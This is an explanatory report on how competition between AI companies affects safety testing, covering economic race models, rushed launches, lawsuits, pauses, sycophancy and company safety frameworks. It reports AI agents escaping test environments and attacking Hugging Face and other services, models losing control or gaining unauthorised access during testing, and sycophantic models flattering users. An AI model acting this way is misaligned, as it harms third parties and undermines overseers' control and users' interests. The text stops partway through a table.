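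At 75%, the result depends on what each company expects its rival to do. Testing is better if the rival will test (3 against 2.5), but releasing is better if the rival will release (2 against 1.5). Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome, in which both release early, a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. An early release loses 2 on average in the first period, but a company that releases alongside its rival bears only half of that loss. A believable promise by the rival to wait would end this race. At 90%, a company would release even if its rival made such a promise.

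With perfect tests, the result depends on two quantities:

gain from going first = *P* × (*k* − ½) × *B*

expected loss from releasing now = λ*L* − (1 − λ)*B*

where *P* is the probability that both technologies are safe. If the gain exceeds the loss, both companies release. If it lies between half the loss and the whole loss, FOMO can start a race. Below that, both test.

Similar technologies make a race more likely, because a lead is most valuable when the rival will also have a safe product to sell. If the flaws in the two technologies were unrelated, *P*, the chance that both are safe, would fall from 60% to 36%. At a 90% share, a race would no longer be certain, but FOMO could still start one. At a 75% share, both companies would test.

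### When each company waits for the other

Real tests miss some flaws, so a company can learn from a rival's launch. In the example with a 60% share, suppose that each company's tests catch only 85% of flaws. If both companies wait, each now expects a payoff of 1.89. If one releases alone, it expects 1.6, while its rival learns whether the shared technology is safe and expects 2.4. Neither wants to release first, even though their combined payoff would be 4 if one did, compared with about 3.8 if both wait. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

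The model also allows the accuracy of the tests and the similarity of the technologies to vary, with liability equal to profit. When the risk is below 50%, an early release makes money on average, so even companies acting together would choose it. If the first mover keeps 75% of the market, a race to the bottom can arise when the risk is between 50% and 60%, and insufficient entry can arise when it's between 60% and about 73%. Above that, there is no distortion, because neither company would release early whether they decided separately or together. These ranges assume that companies settle on the better outcome when two are possible. Fear of missing out (FOMO) makes races possible in more cases, including some where the technologies have nothing in common.

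These percentages, which seem far too high for a catastrophe, depend heavily on liability. If a disaster cost the company 99 times its profit, an early release would lose money on average at any risk above 1%.

Choi and colleagues leave out how much a company spends on making its product safer, and they assume that withdrawing a product ends the harm. That assumption suits a closed model better than an open-weight one, which people can keep running on their own machines.

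### The GPT-4o launch

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 was its first big chance to use a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Three people familiar with the process told The Washington Post, in a report reprinted by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The testers completed the evaluations in one week, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

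OpenAI mostly disputed the conclusion rather than the facts. A member of its preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the tests took a week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but considered a week long enough. The team had done dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with executives that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that had already been tested. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and promised more time in future.

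GPT-4o's testing also extended beyond that week. OpenAI said in a safety update that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess the model's risks, and that the company had built evaluations around weaknesses in earlier versions.

The length of the final test period is fairly well established, but the role of competition is less certain. The most specific claims about Google come from lawsuits. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, plaintiffs alleged in November 2025 that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, learned that Google would present its Gemini model on 14 May and ordered GPT-4o to be launched on 13 May. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, Florida alleges the same one-day head start and says that safety staff demanded more time.

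*Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2026), filed over the death of a 24-year-old user, alleges that Altman "personally overruled his safety team" because he feared falling behind. It also quotes an employee's remark about the launch party, but the Post had published that remark two years earlier, so the quotation doesn't independently confirm the Post's account.

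If the allegation about Google is true, the launch seems motivated more by fear of missing out than by hope of a lasting lead. One day is too short to gather much user data or lock in customers, though it may be enough to win press coverage.

It is also unclear whether longer tests would have prevented the harm described in these lawsuits. The rushed evaluations covered catastrophic risks, while the Carrier complaint concerns a chatbot's emotional effect on a person in crisis. In its first reply to an earlier wrongful-death suit by the Raine family, OpenAI expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing, according to Fortune (2025). It also said GPT-5 was significantly better than GPT-4o at avoiding flattery and emotional reliance.

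### Later complaints about rushed releases

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with months previously. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Both accounts could be accurate. In the model by Choi and colleagues, the important quantity is β, the chance of catching a flaw. A few days of good automated tests could catch more flaws than weeks of manual ones, but they could also miss a problem that appears only after a person has used the AI model for a long time.

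Google and xAI have each released a model before publishing its safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a report some weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental and said it had tested the model internally. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a report in August. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Late reports make it harder for outsiders to check a company's testing, but they don't prove that the company skipped any tests.

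In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

State governments have since made broader accusations. Florida sued in June 2026, blaming harm to users on OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race" (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). Eight more states sued in October. Citing whistleblowers, among others, they accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

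In the October suits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading people about how safe its products were, so they could win without proving that competition shortened any test.

### Accidents during testing

A company that tests first can still cause harm in the meantime, a possibility that the model by Choi and colleagues leaves out. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

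California sued in November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. That claim about motive is disputed, but the complaint also contains more concrete evidence. Bonta's office says OpenAI admitted to it that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

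OpenAI responded that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major lab had identified, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). The company also said it took the problem seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office.

This defence has some support. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing, after the company accidentally gave them internet access, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But if rival labs' systems share the same weaknesses, their technologies are similar, which makes a race more likely in the model.

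The models involved in the Hugging Face attack were still experimental, so postponing a public launch wouldn't have prevented it. A company under pressure to move quickly can neglect the security of its test environment as well as shorten its tests. But it can also pause the experiments, as OpenAI did.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI had already held back one model before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. Staff found new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new evaluations. Internal use can evidently reveal some of the problems that a public launch would, while exposing fewer people to them.

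On August 18, OpenAI announced a larger pause. It had stopped some training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, for the newest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to the company's statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Many other workloads remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

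OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a research model had gained limited internet access.

Axios noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases, but neither was stopping. The August and September pauses are weak evidence against the race models because both followed an incident. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a company that launched early also stops once it discovers a danger. The July decision is stronger evidence against them because OpenAI held back its AI model before any outside customer could use it.

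OpenAI hasn't published the cost of the pauses, which would be hard to calculate. Customers could keep paying for existing models, so most of the loss would come from releasing new models later. If a new model would raise OpenAI's sales by a tenth, as in the hypothetical Anthropic example, a two-week delay would cost around $190 million, or about 2% of its third-quarter revenue. The actual delay could be shorter if engineers did other useful work during the pause, or longer if restarting took time.

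There is no clear sign that the pauses hurt sales either. OpenAI grew quickly in the third quarter despite the August pause, and insiders blamed the later shortfall on GPT-6.2. It isn't known whether the pauses contributed to that shortfall.

OpenAI's new monitoring could become a greater burden than the pauses because it is permanent. SmarterX, an AI education company, reports that the monitoring will use about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, or roughly one extra chip for every five running those models. A rival that skipped the monitoring could use that computing power to serve customers or train its next model.

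## When customers reward safety, and when they do not

A company that pays for monitoring or longer tests can earn the money back if customers prefer a safer product. Its rivals then have to make their products safer too, or lose sales. Several AI executives think competition already works this way. They seem to be right about failures that customers notice and dislike, but many of the most serious risks are not failures of that kind.

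### The case that competition raises safety

Anthropic has long described its strategy as a "race to the top", in which rivals improve safety because customers, staff or governments reward the safer company. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company wanted to show "that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially", and so get AI companies to compete on safety. Amodei also warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and asks AI companies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.

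Mark Zuckerberg (2026), Meta's chief executive, trusts the market more. In a post on X on September 15, he argued that people won't use AI agents that don't do what they ask, so labs that neglect this will fall behind. He added that labs "face significant liability if their models cause harm". As an example, he said that Meta had delayed its agent Muse for several months to work on safety and security, without calling on anyone else to do the same. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, took a similar position that day. He said that a company should pause if it finds its product unsafe, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

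The Muse delay is an example of a company deciding that caution was worth the wait. But Zuckerberg's argument about customers covers only harm to the person using the agent. A criminal who uses an agent to harm others also wants it to do what it's told. Liability could cover the victims, but they would have to trace the damage to the AI company and win in court, and the company would have to be able to pay.

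Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, criticises Zuckerberg himself, accusing him of fuelling political extremism and addicting teenagers to social media. If the accusation is fair, it also counts against Zuckerberg's argument, because people kept using Meta's products anyway.

All the companies in this debate have money at stake. *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다* (정, 2026) points out that strict rules could hold back the open AI systems Meta is promoting, and that Nvidia sells more chips when AI development speeds up. It also reports suspicions that OpenAI and Anthropic want safety rules that would favour large, established companies.

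A race to the top also depends on customers being able to compare how safe companies are. At a conference on the day of Zuckerberg's post, Amodei said it was tempting to call a competitor unsafe after an accident, but more responsible for each company to examine its own record. That may well be good for safety research, but it also means that the people best placed to know which company is safer tell customers less about it.

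### Safety as a way to win sales

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out mathematically when competing firms will pay for safety. One AI provider sells access to its model to several firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot saves an agency money, but it might also give a traveller unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, which costs the agency its reputation or a fine. Each agency's cost per unit sold is

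cost = *a* + *b*/*n*^β

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the extra cost of accidents when safety training is minimal, *n* is the amount of safety data, and β says how fast more data helps. Take *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.1 and β = ½ as an illustration. With one unit of data the cost is 0.40, with four units it is 0.35, and with sixteen it is 0.325, so each improvement takes more data than the last.

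A firm with lower costs sells more, partly at its rivals' expense. Suppose there are two firms. If one sells *q* units and its rival sells *r*, the first can charge a price of

*p* = 1 − *q* − γ*r*

where γ is the substitutability of their products, from 0 for unrelated products to almost 1 for near-identical ones. Each firm chooses the output that earns it the most, given the other's. With γ = 0.5, that output is

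*q* = (1.5 − 2*c* + 0.5*d*)/3.75

where *c* is the firm's own unit cost and *d* is its rival's. Its profit before paying for safety is *q*². Now let each firm decide whether to spend 0.012 on safety data that would cut its unit cost from 0.40 to 0.35:

| Who invests in safety | This firm's profit before the safety bill | After the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0576 | 0.0576 |
| Only this firm | 0.0711 | 0.0591 |
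| Both | 0.0676 | 0.0556 |
| Only the rival | 0.0544 | 0.0544 |

Each firm earns more by investing in safety, whatever its rival does. If the rival doesn't invest, the firm earns 0.0591 instead of 0.0576, and if the rival does, it earns 0.0556 instead of 0.0544. So competition leads both to invest, though both would earn more if they agreed to skimp on safety. Customers benefit because the price falls from 0.64 to 0.61. By Tsoy's formulas, customers gain 0.015 in total, while the two firms together lose 0.004.

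Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. They can also invest more than is best for firms and customers together, though when γ = 0.5 this happens only with at least eight firms.

More competition does not always lead to more safety in Tsoy's model. When a firm whose product has no substitute faces the same choice, investing raises its profit from 0.0900 to 0.1056. That gain of 0.0156 is larger than the 0.0135 gained by a firm that invests alone against a rival, because the firm without a rival sells more units and so benefits more from a saving on each one. For the same reason, each firm spends less on its own safety as more firms enter the market. Making the products more alike reduces this spending at first and then increases it. Competition helps by preventing firms from holding back on safety together, but it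 also leaves each firm with fewer sales over which to spread the cost.

### Why the provider may spend too little

The firms can improve the chatbot with their own data, which suits their business best. The provider's safety training is less specific, but it helps every customer at once, so it becomes more worthwhile as the number of customers grows. With enough customers, the provider does all the safety training.

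The provider negotiates a fee with each firm separately and captures only part of what its work is worth to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safer model would save ten insurers $1 million each and cost the provider $6 million. The model is worth building, but if the provider can raise each fee by only half of the saving, it collects $5 million and doesn't build it. The insurers would willingly pay another $1 million between them, but each negotiates only for itself.

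In Tsoy's model, a provider earns more and invests more in safety when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges per unit of text, which is how most API providers charge. Per-unit pricing raises the customer's cost on every sale, so the customer sells less and can't afford to pay the provider as much.

Tsoy says only that the provider *may* underinvest in safety, because there is also a force in the opposite direction. Competition among the firms makes each of them value safety more than the industry as a whole does, and the provider receives some of that value through higher fees.

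The main model has a single provider, so we can't use it to predict whether competition between OpenAI and Anthropic would solve the problem. Insurers might choose the safer AI model or the cheaper one. Tsoy also assumes that the provider suffers no reputational damage when a customer's chatbot misbehaves. That seems too pessimistic for a company like OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT to consumers under its own name and faces lawsuits from state governments.

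A bigger limitation is that the model excludes catastrophic risk. It deals with small, frequent errors that become predictably rarer as safety data accumulates. Its main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers and to third parties, such as a hospital that never bought the product.

Reputation can also put careful companies at a disadvantage. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Safety versus performance*, modelled a market in which an established company suffers reputational damage if its model isn't safe enough, while a newcomer can more easily avoid that damage. The established company has to give up some performance for safety, so the newcomer can compete with far less data than the established company has. This could make monopoly less likely, but it could also weaken a race to the top, because customers who care mostly about performance can move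 to a company that the public isn't watching.

### What businesses ask for

Businesses say they care about safety. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 600 American technology decision-makers for its 2024 report on generative AI in business. Security and safety were the most common reason for changing models, at 46%, just ahead of price at 44% and performance at 42%.

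This is fairly weak evidence. Survey respondents can tick "security and safety" without giving anything up, and the category combines quite different concerns. A bank might choose it because it's afraid of leaking customers' data, without having any view on whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Contracts are better evidence, since companies have to honour them. In 2023, business customers worried that copyright owners would sue them over AI-generated material. Microsoft promised in September to defend its customers against such claims and pay any resulting damages, subject to conditions. Google made a similar promise in October, OpenAI in November and Anthropic in December. Each company took on part of its customers' risk, which gave it a reason to stop its models from reproducing protected work. Buyers could read the promises, compare them and enforce them in court,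 and competition spread them across the industry in about three months.

*The Moat for AI*, an undated opinion piece from AI Village, goes further and argues that this general kind of protection is most of what AI companies have to sell. It gives the examples of a bank's chatbot that insults customers and a car dealer's chatbot that offers trucks for $1. A business that runs an open-weight model itself has to build the defences against such failures or pay someone else to. The piece offers no data on what buyers pay, but its examples fit Tsoy's model well because they are embarrassing failures that happen in front of the buyer's own customers.

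### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Buyers may want to remove guardrails that protect other people. Anthropic experienced this with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. They signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

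Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26. These dates come from a later court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

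The department could have bought from another company. Instead, Hegseth ordered its contractors and their partners to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. In March the department formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that could expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. It cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

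The original contract was worth about 2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, so the company could afford to lose it. A ban that reached every military contractor was a much larger threat, which an ordinary customer couldn't have made.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department shortly after the sanction. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*. OpenAI says it still has firm limits because the models run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that OpenAI operates and updates. Its stated red lines rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, much like Anthropic's, and also rule out high-stakes automated decisions.

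Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about surveillance "misleading at best". The Decoder also wrote that "all lawful purposes" left a lot of room for interpretation, and asked why the Pentagon had accepted restrictions from OpenAI that it wouldn't accept from Anthropic. If OpenAI is right about its contract, it offered similar protection on terms the Pentagon would accept, but if the critics are right, it won the customer by relaxing a guardrail that Anthropic had kept.

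Consumers took Anthropic's side. Claude rose to number one in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, and Altman and other OpenAI employees answered questions about the contract on X. Few of these users are likely to have expected autonomous weapons to be used against them, so they were rewarding a company largely for protecting other people. They could do so because the dispute was front-page news and easy to understand. It's less clear how much their support was worth to Anthropic, because an App Store ranking reflects a burst of downloads and consumers supply only a small part of the company's revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about fivefold between the end of 2025 and May, so the sanction didn't stop the company from growing quickly, but better models alone could explain that growth.

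The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In May, it was defending the label in court while trying to work out how to use Mythos, the company's most powerful model, against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A company whose product is hard to replace can probably keep an unpopular guardrail for longer. In this case, market power may have protected safety better than competition did.

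The courts have split over the sanction. In August, a federal judge in California called one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). The Pentagon may still stop buying Claude, but it may not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

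On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a different law. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), the majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform tasks the department considered authorised. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the full court to agree, because that court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

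### When users prefer the less safe model

The Pentagon knew exactly which guardrails it didn't want, but ordinary users can push a company in the wrong direction without realising it. Because they like being agreed with, they can encourage sycophancy, which is researchers' term for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Developers train models partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes chose a well-written answer that flattered their views over a correct one, as did automated raters trained on such choices. A model trained on these ratings will learn some flattery.

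Flattery from an AI model can harm users without their noticing. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives with an AI model. After talking to a flattering model, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that followed these preferences would sell more of a product that had become worse for its users.

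On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model praising absurd business ideas and applauding a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed this had weakened another signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process. It trusted the users' reaction and released the update, which it later admitted was the wrong decision.

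The episode gives Zuckerberg's argument some support, since public ridicule forced a correction within days. But the flattery was so extreme that people could laugh at screenshots of it. A milder update in the same direction might have passed every test and pleased customers for months.

Customers don't always welcome efforts to correct sycophancy. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had advertised as less sycophantic. So many users objected that OpenAI brought the old model back for paying subscribers within days. Some of them missed a familiar tool or a warmer tone, so not all of them were asking for flattery.

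Users also dislike being refused. Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers, and found that users chose refusals on ethical grounds far less often than ordinary answers. The gap was smaller when the request was for something plainly illegal. Companies have noticed this preference, and when Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it advertised that the new models were less likely than their predecessors to refuse harmless requests.

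Much of this is progress, because refusing to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program protects nobody. But a company can't judge from complaints or votes which refusals were worth keeping, because the people a good refusal protects aren't the ones voting. Tsoy's model leaves out this conflict by assuming that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful.

### Which kinds of safety buyers can see

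A buyer can check for common failures fairly cheaply. Suppose an insurer puts 1,000 typical questions to two models, one of which gets 5% of them wrong and the other 2%. It can expect about 50 errors from the first and 20 from the second, which is enough to choose between them. But if one model causes a disaster once in a million requests and the other once in ten million, the same trial has about a 99.9% chance of producing no disasters from the worse model. The insurer can't tell from this trial that one model is ten times as likely to cause a disaster, so a provider that spent heavily to reduce that risk can't use the trial to show customers the improvement.

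Competition should most improve reliability, data security and protection against embarrassing output, because buyers can measure these and are harmed when they fail. Some of these improvements also protect people other than the buyers, as when a coding assistant leaves fewer security holes in the software it helps write.

Buyers have much less reason to pay for protection against rare disasters or other people's misuse of a model. They did reward Anthropic for its stand on surveillance and weapons, but only after a public fight with the government, and most safety decisions never make the news. Visibility doesn't solve the problem of flattery, because users can already see it and often like it.

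Outside evaluators could reveal some of the hidden differences. Anthropic has promised to give a team of them ongoing access to its work, similar to an employee's. If evaluators published comparable findings on several companies, a bank could find out which provider was more careful about catastrophic risks. It would still have to decide whether to pay extra for precautions that mostly benefit other people.

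## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Customers and other outsiders can't see most of the precautions a company takes against rare disasters, so they rely largely on its promises. The main ones are in its safety framework, a published policy stating which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. Several frameworks also contain clauses that make the company's commitments depend on how careful its competitors are. These clauses can let one careless company lower everyone's standards, but they can also give companies a reason to be careful together.

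### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The areas it covers are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. For example, a model reaches High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

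OpenAI starts with automated evaluations of a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. Before deciding, it can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. If the model has crossed one, the group judges whether the planned safeguards reduce the risk enough. It can only make recommendations to OpenAI's leaders, who make the final decision and are overseen by a board committee.

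OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and during development as well for a model rated Critical. It promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development as one of these elements.

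The Critical threshold had its first real test in 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on its Astra model in August after finding that it might be Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding on September 1 and called for stronger safeguards. The framework therefore seems to have contributed to a delay that set OpenAI back in its race with rivals, although the Hugging Face attack gave the company another reason for caution. OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the models the company was building.

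### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time.

The full text has several conditions. Before lowering its requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released such a system. It must also:

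- judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge publicly that it is making the change
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show this.

OpenAI can weaken its safeguards only in the area where the rival was careless, so a competitor's unguarded hacking tool wouldn't justify weaker ones against biological weapons. OpenAI also compares a model's biological abilities with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release can't make those abilities count as harmless.

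The reasoning behind the clause is that a safeguard does little good if criminals can use another model. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 dangerous requests and can choose among four companies' models. Three companies block 90% of such requests and the fourth blocks 40%. If all the criminals know this and use the fourth company's model, 600 requests succeed, and the total would still be 600 if the other three lowered their blocking rate to 50%.

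But if the criminals use whichever model they already have, and spread their requests evenly, 225 succeed at first and 525 succeed after the three careful companies relax. The clause allows OpenAI to relax if criminals switch models easily, but not if they stay with the one they have. OpenAI would have to judge how easily they switch, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

This reasoning also works much better for misuse than for accidents. If a rival's model escapes during testing, that doesn't make it any less dangerous for OpenAI's model to escape too.

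A rival's carelessness can also influence OpenAI's decisions when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it routinely considers the risk that other companies' models already create. In the framework, OpenAI promises a public announcement if it lowers its requirements under the clause, but it might not announce a more lenient judgement made under the normal procedure.

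OpenAI appears to have kept the clause at least until September 2026. In May, it published a separate document explaining how it complies with new laws, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). When it assessed Astra in September, it still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework that would require structured evidence of safety before major training runs could continue. It isn't clear whether the new framework will keep the clause.

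### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was stricter. It committed Anthropic to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that kept the risk acceptable.

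Since October 2024, however, a footnote had made an exception to that commitment, allowing Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that separates what the company will do regardless of rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises, for example, to maintain or improve its existing protections against help with biological and chemical weapons. But it no longer promises to follow its recommendations for the industry if its rivals don't.

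The promises to delay now apply to "highly capable" models. As of July, that means a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that causes a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the following commitments about competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
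| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Delay as needed until its own safety measures are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These commitments don't cover a close race in which at least one company is careless, which is probably when Anthropic would find a delay hardest to accept. The company says it would strongly consider pausing even when no commitment requires it. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). But outsiders can't hold the company to a voluntary pause.

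Anthropic described the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which companies acting separately produce a result that none of them wants. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation hadn't yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

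Anthropic also added a duty to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risk from other companies' models, it must also describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. A decision to go ahead on these grounds would at least leave a public record, except for any parts Anthropic removed.

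Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, told Axios that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was perhaps the most striking case because it had talked so much about safety. In Tegmark's view, the companies helped create the race by stalling regulation when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law (Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*).

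Tegmark is right that Anthropic gave up a promise just as it was becoming harder to keep. A company can face a real collective action problem and also welcome a reason to continue. The revision came out the same day Hegseth met Amodei about the Pentagon contract, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the Pentagon caused the change. The dispute was about what customers could do with Claude, which Anthropic covers mainly in a separate usage policy.

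### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

These companies revise their frameworks too, so the table gives the date of each version. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework mostly describe dangerous capabilities, while xAI's Risk Management Framework sets numerical limits on how its models behave.

| Framework | What triggers precautions | How rivals matter |
|---|---|---|
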